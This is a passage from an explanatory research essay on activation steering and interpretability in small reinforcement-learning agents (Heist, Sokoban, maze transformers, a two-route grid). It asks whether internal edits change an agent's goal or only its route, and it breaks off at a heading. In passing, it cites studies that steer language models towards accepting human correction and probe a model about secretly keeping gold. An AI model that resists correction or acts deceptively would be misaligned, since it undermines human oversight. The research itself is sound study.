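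If the level determines which object the network pursues, shifting the level should make the network pursue a different object. The researchers added one constant, *c*, to every activation in a layer, which is equivalent to adding a steering vector with the same number in every position. They tried many values of *c* in the cross maze. The table gives results for conv4a, a late convolutional layer, and conv2a, an earlier one.

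| Layer | Constant added | Object | Share of runs in which the agent took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem | 12% |

The edit worked much better than the other steering methods the researchers tried, including vectors like those used on the maze network. At extreme values, the agent more often collected nothing, but it could usually still reach an object.

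The score from the worked example helps compare the two conv4a edits. The unedited network took the blue key first in 93% of runs, and the green and red keys first in at most 7% each. Blue is the object it normally seeks first, so 93% can stand in for the real-goal rate. The green edit then scores about 1, and the red edit scores between 0.52 and 0.56. Both scores are probably slightly too high, because +4.8 and −5.8 were the best of many values tried. New trials at those two values would give a fairer estimate.

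### The green key or the green key's arm

A score of 1 would be strong evidence of a switch to the green key if the keys had changed arms between trials. The researchers randomised the objects' positions within the arms. This could mean that they reassigned the objects to arms on each trial, but the more literal reading is that each object stayed in its own arm and only its distance from the crossing varied. They mention shuffling objects across the arms only for a later experiment, which also suggests that the keys stayed in the same arms in this one.

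If the green key is always in the upper arm, an edit that simply pushes the agent up will make it take the green key nearly every time, the same result as an edit that directs it to the green key. If the experimenter shuffles the four objects evenly, the green key will be in the upper arm in only a quarter of trials, and the success rate of an edit that pushes the agent up will fall to about 25%. An edit that directs the agent to the green key would keep its 94% success rate.

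It may seem that adding the same number everywhere couldn't favour any direction. But later layers can give different weights to different parts of the map. Suppose a later unit computes a score *s* for moving up, as a weighted sum of the activations. After the edit, the score is

*s*′ = Σ *w*ᵢ(*h*ᵢ + *c*) = *s* + *c* Σ *w*ᵢ

The extra term doesn't depend on the picture. If the weights for "up" sum to 0.5 and those for "down" sum to −0.5, a constant of 4.8 raises the score for "up" by 2.4 and lowers the score for "down" by 2.4 in every maze. A real network also applies a simple function between layers, so the effect would vary with the picture, but it could still favour one arm.

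The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's activations, to find where the network represents its current target and its next move. In conv4a, the probes identified the target with 97.6% accuracy and the direction of movement with 51.7%, compared with about 25% for guessing. The researchers concluded that the network first identifies its target and then computes how to reach it, and that edits to the convolutional layers change the target before the network uses it to choose a direction.

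The two stages overlap more than this suggests. Accuracy for direction was already 63.6% in conv3a, the layer before conv4a, and peaked at only 67.3% in a later layer. An edit to the convolutional layers could therefore affect direction as well as the choice of target.

### A later stage of the game

The network's activations during normal play suggest how the constant might switch the agent from one key to the next. In conv4a, activations are strongly negative in the parts of the maze where the agent still has to go. When the agent collects an object, the activations around that object rise to nearly zero. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 near the end.

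Adding 4.8 to every activation makes the start of a game look more like a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. If this is how the edit works, the network still follows its usual order but has the wrong record of its progress. The edited network would then be closer to the misinformed planner than to an agent that now values green keys.

This explanation fits only some of the results. In conv4a, a larger positive constant should have moved the agent on to the red key and then the gem. But a negative constant produced the most red keys, and no constant brought the gem above about 3%. The researchers suspected some kind of wraparound effect but weren't sure. The conv2a results fit better, since the red key peaked at +0.30 and the gem at +0.40.

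When conv1a, the first layer, was edited, the gem rate reached 50%. The researchers suggested that an edit this early bypasses the learned order because it acts before the network has combined its information about targets. An edit so close to the input image might also cause the network to misidentify one object as another.

The agent's second choice would help test the stage-based explanation. If the network's record is one stage ahead, the agent should go from the green key to the red key and skip the blue one. If the edit has only made green more attractive than blue, the agent should go back for the blue key.

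### Avoiding an open arm

In the second edit, the researchers clamped activations to zero in three arms of the cross and left the fourth alone. If negative activations mark the areas that the agent still needs to visit, this should remove its reason to enter those three arms. The agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the unclamped arm in 100% of tests. In one example, the unedited network headed for the blue key, while the edited one went to the green key in the unclamped arm.

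When the researchers shuffled the objects across the arms, the agent avoided the clamped arms whatever was in them. Someone who saw only the example above might instead conclude that the edit had switched the agent from blue to green.

The shuffle tests whether the edited target is an object. It moves the green key but leaves the edit unchanged, so an agent seeking the green key has to choose a different arm. The agent failed this test because its choice depended on which arms the researchers had clamped. The edit marks a place, much as clamping a cheese channel marks one part of the picture.

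If the edited target is the unclamped arm, however, the shuffle leaves it in place, and the same moves still lead to it. The result shows that the arm's contents don't matter, but not that the agent can reach the arm from elsewhere. When an agent starts at the crossing, going to the upper arm is the same as moving up. Starting it at the far end of the left arm would separate the two, because it would have to go right before it could go up.

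It is also unclear whether the agent was seeking the fourth arm or just avoiding the other three, since an agent that keeps moving and won't enter three of the four arms will end up in the fourth. Leaving two arms unclamped, one with the blue key and one with the red, would be more informative. If the agent chose the blue key whichever of the two arms held it, the clamp would have narrowed the agent's options without changing its order of preference.

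The researchers called the effect repulsion. Clamping 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce it every time, and leaving out one of the 13 reduced the success rate by up to 25%. But an agent might stay out of an arm because it treats the arm as impassable or because nothing there attracts it. Clamping a short stretch of corridor on the only route to an unclamped key would distinguish these explanations, since an agent that just wasn't attracted to that stretch should still walk through it to get the key.

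### Values the network never produces

The researchers also clamped single channels at a single point in a fork-shaped maze that held all four objects. The agent went to different objects depending on the value, which supports the idea that activation level helps specify the target. But most of the successful values were far above the 99.9th percentile of the network's normal activations. The edits show how the trained weights respond to extreme inputs, which may have little to do with how the network normally chooses a key.

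They then used a sparse autoencoder to look for cleaner features to edit. This is a second network that re-describes activations using a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. If the original channels had mixed separate signals for the four objects, the autoencoder might have separated them. It didn't, and its units also drew the agent to different objects depending on the values they were set to.

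Clamping a region to zero is better evidence, because zero is a normal value there once the agent has collected the nearby object. It is still unusual for the value to be zero while the object remains in view, since the object normally disappears when the agent collects it. The researchers were more cautious about the added constant. It reliably changed the agent's choice, but they could not be certain that it acted through the pathway the network uses to choose targets.

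All these results come from one small network in one game, and most come from a single checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training). The pattern of negative activations also appeared at other checkpoints, but the details of individual channels changed, so the 13 channels that mattered in this checkpoint may not matter in another. Target selection might also work differently in a larger network.

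### The missing barrier

None of these tests put a barrier between the agent and its edited target. The cross has no locks, and the path to the object is open once the agent has chosen the correct arm.

The locks in Heist can serve as obstacles. An experimenter could put the green key behind the blue lock, leave the blue key in the open and add 4.8 to conv4a. An agent that seeks the green key and can work out how to get it should collect the blue key first, even if this takes it away from the green one. An agent whose record of the game is one stage ahead might go straight to the lock and get stuck. Collecting the blue key first would prove little, though, because the unedited network also collects blue and then green.

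A better test would put a wall between the agent and the green key, with a gap at the wall's left end in half the trials and at its right end in the other half. The blue key would be within easy reach on the agent's side. The start, the keys and the edit would stay the same, but the agent would have to set off in opposite directions in the two versions. The route would also be a detour if the agent started close to the wall and had to move away from it first to reach either gap. The unedited network should take the blue key first, so if the edited network skips the blue key and reaches the green one whichever end the gap is at, neither a fixed push in one direction nor its old key order would explain the result. Running the unedited network in the same mazes with the blue key already collected would show how often it gets through the gap when the green key is its next target.

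## Obstacles written into a network's plan or map

In the maze and the key game, researchers changed where the agent was heading and left its routes open. They can also leave its goal alone and edit some of the network's activations to mark a path as one the agent won't take, while the picture of the level still shows that path as open. If the agent then reaches its goal another way, it has got round an obstacle that exists only in its activations.

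These experiments also matter for edited targets. If a network can't get around a wall to reach the goal it learned in training, then its failure to get around one to reach an edited target is weak evidence that the edit didn't change its goal.

### A network that plans where to push boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid with walls. The agent pushes a box by stepping onto the box's square, and it can't pull. A box in a corner can't be moved again, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

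*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards alone, without being given a simulator or a search procedure. The network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board, and it runs through all three layers three times before each move. Unlike the maze network, it carries activations over from one move to the next, so it has memory that could hold a plan. After training on 900,000 levels, it solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen.

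To look for a plan, the researchers trained two kinds of probe. For each square, one predicted whether the agent would step onto it again before the end of the level and, if so, in which direction. The other predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and which way. Both had five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. A probe saw only the 32 activations for that square in one layer. If *g* is the list of activations and *w*ₖ is the probe's list of weights for answer *k*, the score for that answer is

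*l*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *g*

and the probe gives the answer with the highest score.

"Never" is correct for most squares, so the researchers used an accuracy measure that weights all five answers equally and has a maximum of 1. According to Bush's blog post *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, the probes scored above 0.8 for the agent's moves and above 0.86 for the boxes' moves. Probes that received the board instead of the activations scored 0.2 and 0.25.

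The answers for all 64 squares usually join into routes from boxes to targets, and "plan" here refers to these routes. The plan links moves to squares rather than to time steps. When the researchers trained probes to predict the agent's move a fixed number of steps ahead, probes that read the activations did only slightly better than probes that read the board.

### Marking squares as never to be entered

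The edit uses the probe's own weights. To mark a square as one the agent will never enter, the researchers added the weights for "never" to the activations for that square:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*

This raises the probe's score for "never" on the edited square by *w* · *w*, which is always positive, so the higher score is not evidence about the network. The informative results are how the plan changes on the other squares and what the agent does.

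Bush and colleagues built two types of level. In the first, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can get there by a short path or a long one. This small invented map shows the idea:

```
. . . . .
u       .
S n n n R
```

The agent starts at S and has to reach R, the entrance to the area with the boxes. The short path takes four steps and the long one takes eight. At every step, the edit marks the squares labelled n as "never". It also marks u, the first square of the long path, as one the agent will enter moving up. This nudge stops once the agent steps onto u.

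In the second type of level, three boxes are next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth box to its target by a short or a long route. The researchers marked the short route as one that no box would take and marked the box's starting square with the first push of the long route.

There were 200 levels of each type. Without the edit, the agent takes the short route. An edited trial counted as a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers repeated the edits with vectors of similar size from untrained probes with random weights. Each figure in the table is an average over five probes.

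| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 200 levels of each type are only 25 designs, each in eight orientations. A long path that begins upwards in one orientation begins to the right in another, so an edit that always pushed the agent the same way would fail in most orientations.

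The random probes did surprisingly well on the agent's routes, but their results varied widely. In layer 3 they averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of the five probes must have succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels. It seems that arbitrarily disturbing the squares on the short path is sometimes enough to make the agent take the long one. This weakens the case that the added vector has to mean "never", but not the case that the agent can reroute, since it still solved those levels by the long path. The box routes in layer 3 are better evidence about the vector's meaning, because the random probes hardly ever worked there.

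About a fifth of the box levels failed even in layer 3, which is harder to explain. The edit may have been too weak, or the agent may have trouble pushing a box the long way round. The agent's success rate with real walls on the short route would distinguish between these explanations, much as the real-goal rate does in the score for blocked layouts.

### Closing one path and nudging towards another

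The edit both closes the short route and points to the long one, which makes the result harder to interpret. If the pointing alone makes the agent take the long route, the experiment no longer tests how the agent responds to an obstacle.

Bush and colleagues also tried the nudge alone, without marking the short route. Success fell for both types of level, but much more for the agent's routes than for the boxes' routes. They suggest that the network plans its own path largely by avoiding certain squares, whereas its plans for boxes depend more on the directions marked along the way. The results for the agent's routes are therefore better evidence of rerouting, because a good part of the effect on box routes may come from the first push, which the researchers supplied.

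This doesn't prove that closing the short path is enough by itself, since both parts of the edit might be necessary. The trials with no nudge are the purest obstacle tests. The researchers varied the number of marked squares on the long route from none to three, as well as the strength of the added vectors. Extra marks helped when the vectors were weak but hurt when they were strong, probably because the edit pushed the activations too far from their normal values. If the agent had simply been following the marks, adding more should have helped more consistently.

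The nudge also covers very little of the route. In the invented map, it can explain the step from S to u, but the agent then has seven more steps to take. Those steps are weak evidence, since the agent is only following a corridor and has little reason to turn back while the short path is still marked. Pictures of the plan are more informative. Four steps into the example levels, the probes show a plan along the long route, including squares that the edit had not touched.

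A sharper test would leave out the nudge and offer two unmarked routes around the marked squares, one of them a dead end. An agent that only avoided marked squares would enter the dead end about as often as the open route.

### Keeping a corridor clear

In another experiment, the edit gave the agent less help with how to reach the goal. The researchers made 200 levels in which a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. The obvious first move, pushing the near box onto the near target, blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent made this mistake in all 200 levels. When the researchers made it stand still for a few steps first, giving the network longer to run, it solved the great majority of them.

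They then let the agent move at once, but added a vector marking the mouth of the corridor as a square it would walk through. This was highly successful in layer 2. The mark didn't specify where to push the box, so the agent had to work that out itself. It moved the box out of the way, entered the corridor and solved the level. This is closer to James's "varying means" than the marked detours are, because the agent had to take another action to make the marked step possible.

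The result depended on which layer the researchers edited. In layer 3, marking which way to push the box worked much better than marking the mouth of the corridor. In layer 2, marking the push direction did no better than random vectors. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its own path and the boxes' routes in layer 2 or just after it. A mark added after this step may fail even though the network can use the same information earlier.

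### Real walls that come and go

The agent's response to real walls helps in judging these edits. Bush and colleagues ran five example levels in which a new wall appeared after the agent's first step, blocking the route the agent had planned for a box. In all five, the network formed a new plan over the next few steps. In one level, it had planned to push a box straight down to a target, and it changed the plan to pushing the box right, down, left and then up.

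The Sokoban network has an easier task than the successor agent in the worked example, because it receives the whole board at every step and was trained on hundreds of thousands of different layouts. In these examples it stopped following the plan in its memory, though it could have continued despite those advantages.

Removing a wall had less effect. In five levels where this opened a shorter route for a box, the network changed its plan in three and kept the longer route in the other two. Bush and colleagues suspect that it treats some plans as finished and stops looking for alternatives.

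Ten examples are too few to estimate a success rate, but the difference matters for test design. An agent that ignores a new shortcut may still be pursuing the same target. Blocking its current route is a fairer test, because the agent then fails if it keeps its old plan.

### How a dead end drops out of the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a separately trained Sokoban network of the same design. They found they could read the plan without probes. Fifty-nine of the network's 96 channels represent future moves. In one, a high activation on a square means that a box there will go right.

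When the network receives the board, it starts its plan by activating a few squares next to the boxes and the targets. Its weights then extend these segments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. The weights that continue a route in a straight line are larger than those that turn it, so the network tries straight routes first. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

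Walls produce negative values in these channels, and the same weights that extend a route also carry those values back along it. Suppose squares a, b and c lead to a wall. Each square starts with a value of 1 and the wall has −1, and at each pass a square takes 0.9 times the value of the next square. After one pass c has a value of −0.9, after two passes b has −0.81, and after three passes a has −0.73. The whole branch is now negative, so the plan can switch to another direction at the junction before a. The real network's calculation is more complicated, but negative values spread in much the same way.

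In one large level, the plan grew backwards from a target to a junction and continued along the straight branch, which turned a corner and ran into a wall. Negative values then spread back along the branch and weakened it. The other direction at the junction became active, and the plan grew that way until it met the route coming from the box.

To check the explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values at the wall positive. The branch stayed active, and the plan ran straight through the wall. They repeated the edit in 512 levels, at points where part of a plan had lost more than half its activation just after a neighbouring square turned negative. The edit prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold moves more than about ten steps away, and in 48.9% for channels that hold nearer moves. A lower figure is expected for nearer moves because negative values in those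 channels also help select the direction.

This edit is the reverse of the one Bush and colleagues made. It erases a wall from the network's activations but leaves it on the board. The edited network plans an impossible route, but to the same target as before. An agent can therefore fail an obstacle test because an edit has damaged its handling of walls, even if its goal is intact.

The same mechanism may explain why marking squares as "never" works. If the added vector lowers the values on the short route, the drop could spread back to the fork just as it does from a real wall. This is plausible but not certain, because the two studies edited different networks in different ways.

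### Long detours take time

If information about a dead end travels a square or so at a time, longer detours should take longer to plan. Bush and colleagues found this pattern in levels with a corridor that the agent must not block. The agent solved at least half the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but it had to stand still for three steps to do as well when the corridor was 14 squares long. An edited agent might therefore fail a long detour that it could manage after a short pause.

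Long distances can also make the network fail completely. Taufeeque and colleagues' network solved a winding level on a 20 × 20 board but failed on larger versions of it, because the activations faded as the plan grew longer. When the researchers scaled up some of the weights that maintain the plan, the network solved the level at 40 × 40, presumably with the same goal as before.

The way the plan grows also explains the network's preference for short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues put two unfinished routes for the same box in the network's starting memory, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter. Short routes normally win because the network completes them first. An edit could therefore make this kind of agent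 take a longer route without changing how much it values a short trip.

Taufeeque and colleagues also criticised probe-based edits like those in the earlier study, arguing that probes give weight to some channels that merely correlate with the plan. They tested both kinds of edit on 10,000 moves from ordinary levels, trying to make the network choose a different next move. Editing the agent-movement channels directly worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for edits based on a probe of the agent's movements. For box movements the figures were closer, at 86.3% and 82.5%.

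The 20.7% is far below the 98.8% in the table, but the two figures come from very different tests. The 10,000 moves included many pushes, and the agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Bush and colleagues used levels with a clear choice between two paths and marked several squares at once.

Four more networks trained from different random starts developed similar channels and ways of extending a plan. The account is still incomplete, since it doesn't explain why moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the plan. Passing or failing on a single blocked layout is therefore weak evidence about such a network.

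### Extra openings in a written maze

An earlier study edited a network's map of a maze instead of its plan. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), Spies, Edwards and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to solve mazes written as text. The text lists every pair of neighbouring squares with an opening between them, then gives the start and the target. The network must write the path one square at a time.

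The researchers studied two of these networks, nicknamed Stan, which solved 96.6% of mazes, and Terry, which solved 94.3%. They differ mainly in how they keep track of the order of the text. In both, the first layer gathers information about the two squares of each opening into the activations at the semicolon that follows them. A sparse autoencoder, the method that failed to separate the four objects in the key game, worked better here. It found a single feature for each opening in Terry, while each opening in Stan involved its own feature and a second one that all the openings shared.

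Spies and colleagues then switched an opening on by setting its feature to the highest value they had seen it take, or off by setting the feature to zero. They tried 200 examples for each opening. An edit succeeded if the network wrote the correct path for the altered maze. In one example, switching on an opening made Terry take a path through what the text described as a wall.

Like the mouse's mazes, the original mazes here have no loops, so removing an opening from the path leaves no way to the target. Adding an opening creates a loop, and so a second route. The switch-on trials therefore test whether the network takes a shortcut that exists only in its activations. They succeeded in 35% of cases with Stan.

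The switch-off trials come closer to an obstacle test. Their text already included the extra opening, and the edit was supposed to cancel it so that the network would go back to the remaining route. All of these edits failed in Stan. However, the extra opening made the text longer than anything in Stan's training, and Stan can't solve such mazes even without an edit, so these failures don't show that it can't reroute.

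Spies and colleagues found that switching openings on works better than switching them off, and they suggest that the networks rely more on signs that an opening is present than on signs that it is absent. Stan's failures have another cause, so the evidence for this comes from Terry, which can handle longer texts. Another possible explanation is that the network stores information about an opening in more than one place. Setting one feature to zero would then leave the rest intact, while a strong false signal might be enough to add an opening.

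Stan's results also show that a real change is not always a suitable benchmark for an internal one. Stan could sometimes use an extra opening when an edit supplied it, but failed when the text listed one. It would therefore make no sense here for a score to treat performance on the longer text as the ceiling.

### The same boxes on the same targets

None of these edits installed a new goal. In the Sokoban experiments with two routes, a trial counted as a success only if all four boxes ended up on the targets they had to reach anyway. In the corridor levels, the edit helped the agent achieve the goal it had been failing to achieve. The transformers still wrote paths to the target named in the text, and the edits changed only their record of the openings. They resemble the misinformed planner in the worked example, except that their false information was about the walls instead of the food.

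The "never" marks may have given the Sokoban agent a small new goal of staying off certain squares. The results so far don't exclude this, because the agent always had another route. The zeroed arms in the key game left a similar doubt about whether the agent was avoiding them or just had no reason to enter. To test the Sokoban agent, the experimenter could put real walls across every other route, so that it could reach the boxes only by crossing the marked squares. If the agent crossed them, the marks had only changed its choice between routes. If it stayed put and left the level unsolved, the marks could be working as an aversion or as an imaginary wall, and it would take a further test to tell which.

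To edit the goal itself, a researcher would have to change what the network treats as a target. Taufeeque and colleagues identified eight channels that respond mainly to targets, which would be a natural place to start. The edit could mark an empty square as a target and hide a real one. If the agent pushed a box to the empty square, the experimenter could then block its route with a real wall. The network can often plan round such a wall to reach a real target, so comparing the two cases would be informative. To get the box round the wall, the plan would have to grow from the false target as it does from a real one. If the edit affected only the agent's next push, the box would be left against the wall.

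## Steering a network towards one of two routes

The edits to the Sokoban network changed its route to test how it handles obstacles. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) wanted to change the route itself. They tried to make a small network favour one of two equally short routes to its goal. The edit isn't meant to change where the agent ends up, so even an agent that always takes the chosen route has not necessarily gained a new goal.

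### Two ways round a wall

The grid has eight squares around a wall:

```
a b c
S   G
d e f
```

The agent has to get from S to G. The upper route goes through a, b and c, the lower route goes through d, e and f, and each takes four steps. Poupart and colleagues trained the network only to reach G and then froze its weights. Like the maze network, it has no memory, so its activations depend only on what it currently observes. It draws each move at random from the probabilities it computes, so some runs go up and others go down. It took the upper route with probability 0.43.

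The standard way to build a steering vector from such runs comes from work on language models. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) wrote pairs of prompts that contained the same multiple-choice question. One prompt ended with the letter of an answer that showed a certain behaviour, and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The vector was the average difference between the activations at the two letters. Adding it could change a model's answers considerably, and in one model it raised the average probability of answers that accept human correction from 0.57 to 0.83.

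For the grid, Poupart and colleagues averaged the activations over all steps of the successful upper-route runs and subtracted the average for the successful lower-route runs.

### What remains after the subtraction

At S the network observes the same thing in every run, so it computes the same activations, *h*. In one run it then happens to draw "up" and in another "down". The difference between the two runs at the moment of choice is therefore

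*h* − *h* = 0

The averages also include the later steps. With one run along each route and no wasted moves, the whole vector is

*v* = ¼ [(*h*ₐ − *h*_d) + (*h*_b − *h*ₑ) + (*h*_c − *h*_f)]

where *h*ₐ is the list of activations at square a, and so on. Every term compares squares that the agent reaches after it has chosen. The vector therefore contains information about being in the top row, which is a consequence of going up, and nothing about the choice to go up.

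Adding the vector at S should make the network's activations more like those it has in the top row. But an agent in the top row has no reason to go up, since it goes right twice and then down at c. The vector might therefore push the agent slightly towards the wrong route. The results weakly suggest this. The upper-route probability fell from 0.43 to 0.41 when the researchers added the vector, and the lower-route probability fell from 0.57 to 0.52 when they reversed it. These changes are too small to rely on, because the results varied by about 0.07 between repetitions.

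A vector can thus show which route an agent is on without giving any control over which route it takes. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar result in a language model that often invented answers to questions about nonexistent places. A difference between average activations perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones. The researchers added this difference to the activations to make the model decline questions about invented things, but the model declined fewer of them.

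Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already noticed a related problem with reading activations after the answer. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, they asked a model whether to secretly keep some buried gold. They filled in the letter for keeping it and added a vector meant to make the model seek wealth, but the model still advised against keeping the gold. The activations at that letter apparently didn't represent a decision to act that way. To remedy this, they adjusted the vector until it made whole responses of the desired kind more likely.

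In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared successful and failed runs of networks that control robots. On ten kitchen tasks, a vector made by subtraction helped one network slightly, raising its average success rate from 43% to 47%. A filter that kept the patterns typical of successes and weakened those typical of failures raised it to 80%. On the two-route grid, however, the agent still chose each route about half the time with the same kind of filter. This is probably because a robot's failure often builds up from small early errors, so activations in successful and failed runs can differ before the decisive moment. On the grid, there is no such difference to compare before the agent chooses.

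### Crediting the move

Poupart and colleagues built their own vector from the moves instead. For each move *a* that the agent made after observing *o*, they calculated how to change the activations *h* so that the network would become more likely to make that move. They then weighted the result by how the run turned out and averaged over all moves:

*v* = average of (*r* − *b*) ∇ₕ log *π*(*a* | *o*)

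Here *π*(*a* | *o*) is the probability of the move, and ∇ₕ is the direction in which changing the activations raises its logarithm fastest. The score *r* is 1 for a run that succeeds by the upper route and −1 for one that succeeds by the lower route. The baseline *b*, such as the average score, reduces noise. (The full formula has an extra factor for runs that come from a different policy.)

With one run along each route the average score is zero, and the two moves at S together contribute a multiple of

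∇ₕ log *π*(up | S) − ∇ₕ log *π*(down | S)

This is the direction that makes "up" more likely relative to "down". The agent made different moves in the two runs, so the direction isn't zero even though *h* is the same in both.

Later moves matter much less. If a network raises its score for a move slightly, the logarithm of that move's probability rises by 1 − *p* times as much, where *p* is the current probability. This factor is 1 − 0.42 = 0.58 for going up at S, but only 0.09 for going right at a, which the network already does 91% of the time. The method therefore gives most of the credit to the fork without anyone specifying where it is.

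The researchers compared the vectors with fine-tuning, or training the network's weights further towards the preferred route. They also tried random vectors. With each method, they tried to steer the network towards the upper route and then towards the lower one.

| Edit | Upper-route probability, aiming for upper | Lower-route probability, aiming for lower | Average steps, aiming for upper |
|---|---|---|---|
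| None | 0.43 | 0.57 | 4.36 |
| Random vector | 0.45 | 0.57 | 4.36 |
| Contrastive vector | 0.41 | 0.52 | 4.33 |
| Policy-gradient vector | 0.82 | 0.83 | 4.54 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.92 | 4.59 |

The policy-gradient vector steered the agent towards the upper route almost as well as fine-tuning did, although it has only 32 numbers and fine-tuning adjusts 484. It worked just as well when the researchers built it from a single run along each route. The paths stayed close to the minimum of four steps, so the agent was still heading for G.

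### The upper route or just "up"

The researchers add the same vector on every square, so it can also affect the agent's moves beyond the fork. They report the probability of each move on each square, averaged over five vectors, each built from one run per route. At S, the probability of going up rose from 0.42 to 0.73, and the probability of going down fell from 0.54 to 0.19. At c, where the agent has to go down to reach G, the probability of going down fell from 0.93 to 0.75, and the probability of going up rose from 0.05 to 0.19.

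On both squares, the odds of "up" against "down" became almost five times as high, rising from 0.78 to 3.8 at S and from 0.054 to 0.25 at c. The edit looks like a roughly constant bias towards "up". It changes the route because the two moves were almost equally likely at S before the edit. The agent still reaches G because "down" was so much more likely at c that it remains the more likely move after the edit. If the agent stays in place when it tries to move off the grid, the extra attempts to go up at c are enough to explain the slightly longer paths.

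One of these squares, d, also provides a small relocation test. If being on the upper route had become a goal in itself, an agent at d might turn back towards S. The edited network goes right from d 97% of the time and up 2%, the same as before the edit. A strong preference for the upper route is therefore unlikely, but a weak one is still possible, because turning back would make the trip to G two steps longer.

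On this grid the upper route always starts with a step up, so the results can't show whether the edit favours the route or the step. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, separated the two in a comparable case. They built vectors to change how language models judge behaviour, with A standing for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". They then changed what the letters stood for without changing the vectors.

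With the original letters, the vectors shifted the models towards the intended answer by 4.63, measured as a change in log likelihood relative to the opposite answer. When A stood for "expected", B for "taboo" and C for "normal", the vectors still shifted the models towards the old letter by 3.00, while the shift towards the intended meaning was −0.33. In all five rearrangements, the shift towards the old letter was larger than the shift towards the intended meaning. On another set of social judgements, the shift towards the meaning was larger, so each vector is worth checking.

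Poupart and colleagues' experiments with simulated football raise the same question. They built a vector to make a team complete more passes, and the average rose from 6.0 to 29.8 per match. Attempted passes rose from 12.8 to 64.0, so the completion rate stayed at about 47%. The game has actions for passing, and the edit could have produced this pattern simply by making the players choose them more often. That could also explain why similar vectors increased passing against opponents that the researchers hadn't used to build them. The team's results didn't improve, but five matches are too few to say much about them.

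### A prediction for the blocked route

Poupart and colleagues report no trial in which they blocked the preferred route, so the outcomes described here are predictions. With a wall on b, an agent that prefers the upper route but still has G as its goal should go down from S and take the lower route. If the edit only forces the agent to turn up at S, the agent should go up to a and stall there, or come back to S and go up again.

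Putting the wall on *a* would make the test weaker. An agent with a forced turn would be stuck at S, but the edited network still chooses "down" there 19% of the time, so the agent would escape after about five attempts on average and reach G by luck.

The network in the study probably couldn't take either test, because it doesn't seem to observe walls. Its size gives this away. A network with two hidden layers of 16 units and four possible moves has 484 adjustable numbers only if it has eight inputs:

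(8 × 16 + 16) + (16 × 16 + 16) + (16 × 4 + 4) = 484

The grid also has eight squares, so the inputs probably indicate which square the agent is on. With a wall on b, the edited network would keep trying to go right from a. It goes down from there less than 0.5% of the time, so it would be stuck for more than 200 steps on average, while the unedited network would be stuck for about 100. The edited network would stall in more runs, but only because it goes up first in about 79% of runs, compared with 44% for the unedited one. Someone who compared only how often the two networks reached G might wrongly conclude that the edit had weakened the goal.

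Further training with the wall in place wouldn't solve the problem, because the result would reflect both the edit and the new training. A fair test needs a network that observes the walls and was trained on grids where either route may be closed. The experimenter would first check that the unedited network takes whichever route is open, as the Sokoban network often did when a wall appeared. They would then build the vector on open grids, add it, and close the upper route.

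Even then, a plain upward push could pass if it was weak. Suppose that with b closed, the unedited network goes down from S 98% of the time and up 1% of the time. A push that multiplied the odds of "up" by five would still leave the agent taking the open route about 95% of the time. Multiplying the odds by a hundred would send it up about half the time. By contrast, an agent that compares whole routes and adds a bonus for reaching G by the upper one would never choose the closed route, however large the bonus, because that route no longer leads to G.

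The experimenter should therefore repeat the test with the vector at increasing strengths. Success at high strength would be good evidence for a route preference, but failure would be harder to interpret because a very strong vector can disrupt the network in other ways. Testing the same vector on an open grid would show whether the agent can still reach G.

The experimenter could also use a grid where the upper route starts with a step left and the lower route with a step right. A push towards "up" shouldn't affect whether the agent first steps left or right. If the edited agent still took the upper route, and took the lower one when a wall blocked the upper, the edit would have changed its preferred route but not its goal.

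## Language model agents in grids and tool tasks

The network on the two-route grid couldn't observe walls, so blocking its route would have revealed little about its goal. A language model agent can read a map that shows the walls and receive its goal in plain words. But it may still be bad at getting around obstacles, so a failed detour after an edit is weak evidence about its goal until researchers know how often the unedited agent fails.

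Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, measured this for OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. At each step the model receives the whole grid as text, with symbols for the walls, the agent and the goal, but no record of its earlier moves. It writes some reasoning and then answers up, down, left or right.

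### How well the unedited agent gets round walls

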